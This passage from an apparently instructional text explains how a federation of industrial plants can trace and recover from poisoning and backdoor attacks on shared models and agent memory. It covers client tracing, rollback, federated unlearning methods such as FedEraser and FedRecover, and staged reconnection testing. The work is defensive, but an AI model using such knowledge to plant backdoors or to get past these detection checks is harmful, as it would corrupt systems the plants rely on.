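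*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method for finding compromised clients that calculates an influence score for each client and looks for groups with similar scores. Most of its tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The smallest group the method could recognise had seven members, and for a dataset with only 40 clients the researchers entered every score twice. The method would need changes to work in a federation of five plants.

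Five plants could instead train five new models, leaving out a different plant each time. If the fault disappears from only one model, the plant left out of that model is the likely source. Like removing single notes, this can fail when two plants cause the same fault.

### Finding what came from the source

Removing the source of contamination leaves its effects in later versions of the shared model, in the copies that plants adapted to their own machines, and in memory entries derived from that source.

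If the software kept provenance records, investigators can use them to identify these descendants. Otherwise, they can search for the false value, but a search for "110 °C" will miss a note that says the bearing ran safely when hot. They should also check entries written by any agent that read the original.

The date of the first bad contribution determines how far to roll back the model. An intruder who stays for 42 days, the average given earlier for ransomware groups, could affect six weekly versions of the model. A federation that keeps only the last four would have no clean version left.

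### Restoring or retraining a model

A rollback replaces the contaminated model with a version from before the first bad contribution. It is quick, but it discards what uncompromised plants have contributed since. They can recover much of this by repeating the later rounds without the compromised plant, if they still have their data. Engineers can restore a shared memory to a clean snapshot in the same way, then review the newer entries before adding them again.

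If no clean version of the model exists, the safest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the compromised plant. Federated unlearning is designed to achieve nearly the same result with less work. It was originally meant to remove the influence of clients that withdraw their data, but it can also remove that of a known attacker.

Simply subtracting the attacker's past updates does not work. In the earlier ten-plant example, the best parameter value is 0 for nine plants and 1 for the tenth, whose data are corrupted. After 50 rounds, the shared value is about 0.10. The tenth plant's updates add up to about 2.26, because they kept raising the value while the other plants' updates lowered it. Subtracting them gives −2.16, which is much further from the correct value of 0 than the contaminated value was.

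FedEraser, a method that Gaoyang Liu and others published in 2021, avoids this by having the remaining clients train briefly again. Each corrected update takes its direction from the new training and its length from the stored updates. The clients do less work than in a complete retraining, but they still have to take part.

Cao, Jia, Zhang and Gong designed FedRecover in 2022 to reduce the clients' work further. The server stores every shared model and every client's update during normal training. After someone has identified the malicious clients, the server repeats the training without them and estimates what each honest client would have sent:

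new update ≈ old update + H · (new model − old model)

H describes how a client's update changes when the model changes. In the ten-plant example, an honest plant moves the parameter halfway to 0, so H is −0.5. In the second round, the contaminated value was 0.05 and the honest plant sent −0.025. In the repeated training, the value is 0, so the estimated update is −0.025 − 0.5 × (0 − 0.05) = 0, which is exactly what the plant would have sent.

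Real models have too many parameters for the server to calculate H exactly, so it approximates H from the stored history. To keep errors from building up, clients compute real updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals between them, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. Suppose the original training took 500 rounds, and clients compute real updates in the first 20, the last five and every tenth round in between. If no estimate looked abnormal, they would compute updates in about 72 rounds, or 86% fewer than in the original training.

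Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover restored accurate models after both untargeted attacks and backdoors. Jiang, Shen and colleagues object that FedRecover has to store the complete training history and restart from the initial model. Their rival method, Crab, proposed in 2024, stores selected information and restarts from a later version of the model that the attackers had hardly affected.

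The storage FedRecover requires may be manageable for plants. At four bytes per parameter, ten plants training a 262,000-parameter model for 500 rounds would produce about 5 GB of updates, and a 100-million-parameter model would produce about 2 TB. Secure aggregation is a greater obstacle, because it hides the individual updates that FedRecover needs.

FedRecover also depends on finding every malicious client. If one remains, the server will reproduce its influence in the recovered model. Saving computing time matters for phones and small devices, but a group of a few plants with ordinary servers can often retrain completely. Full retraining avoids FedRecover's estimation errors, but it doesn't help if an attacker has gone unnoticed or a plant's stored data are contaminated.

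### Testing before reconnecting

A restored model should pass the same class-by-class tests as a new model, plus a test based on the incident. If the old model missed cracks in poor light, this test needs enough images of such cracks to show whether the restored model detects them.

One correct answer is weak evidence that an agent's memory is clean. If a false entry affects 17% of sessions, a single test will miss it 83% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of missing it every time falls to about 2%. The questions should vary in wording, because different wording can retrieve different entries.

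Plants can then reconnect in stages. A repaired plant might first receive shared models and read the shared memory, while the aggregator and the other plants ignore its contributions. It can start contributing again once its updates and entries pass checks for several rounds. Because a backdoor can weaken and later recover, operators should repeat the incident test during this period and keep the clean version ready.
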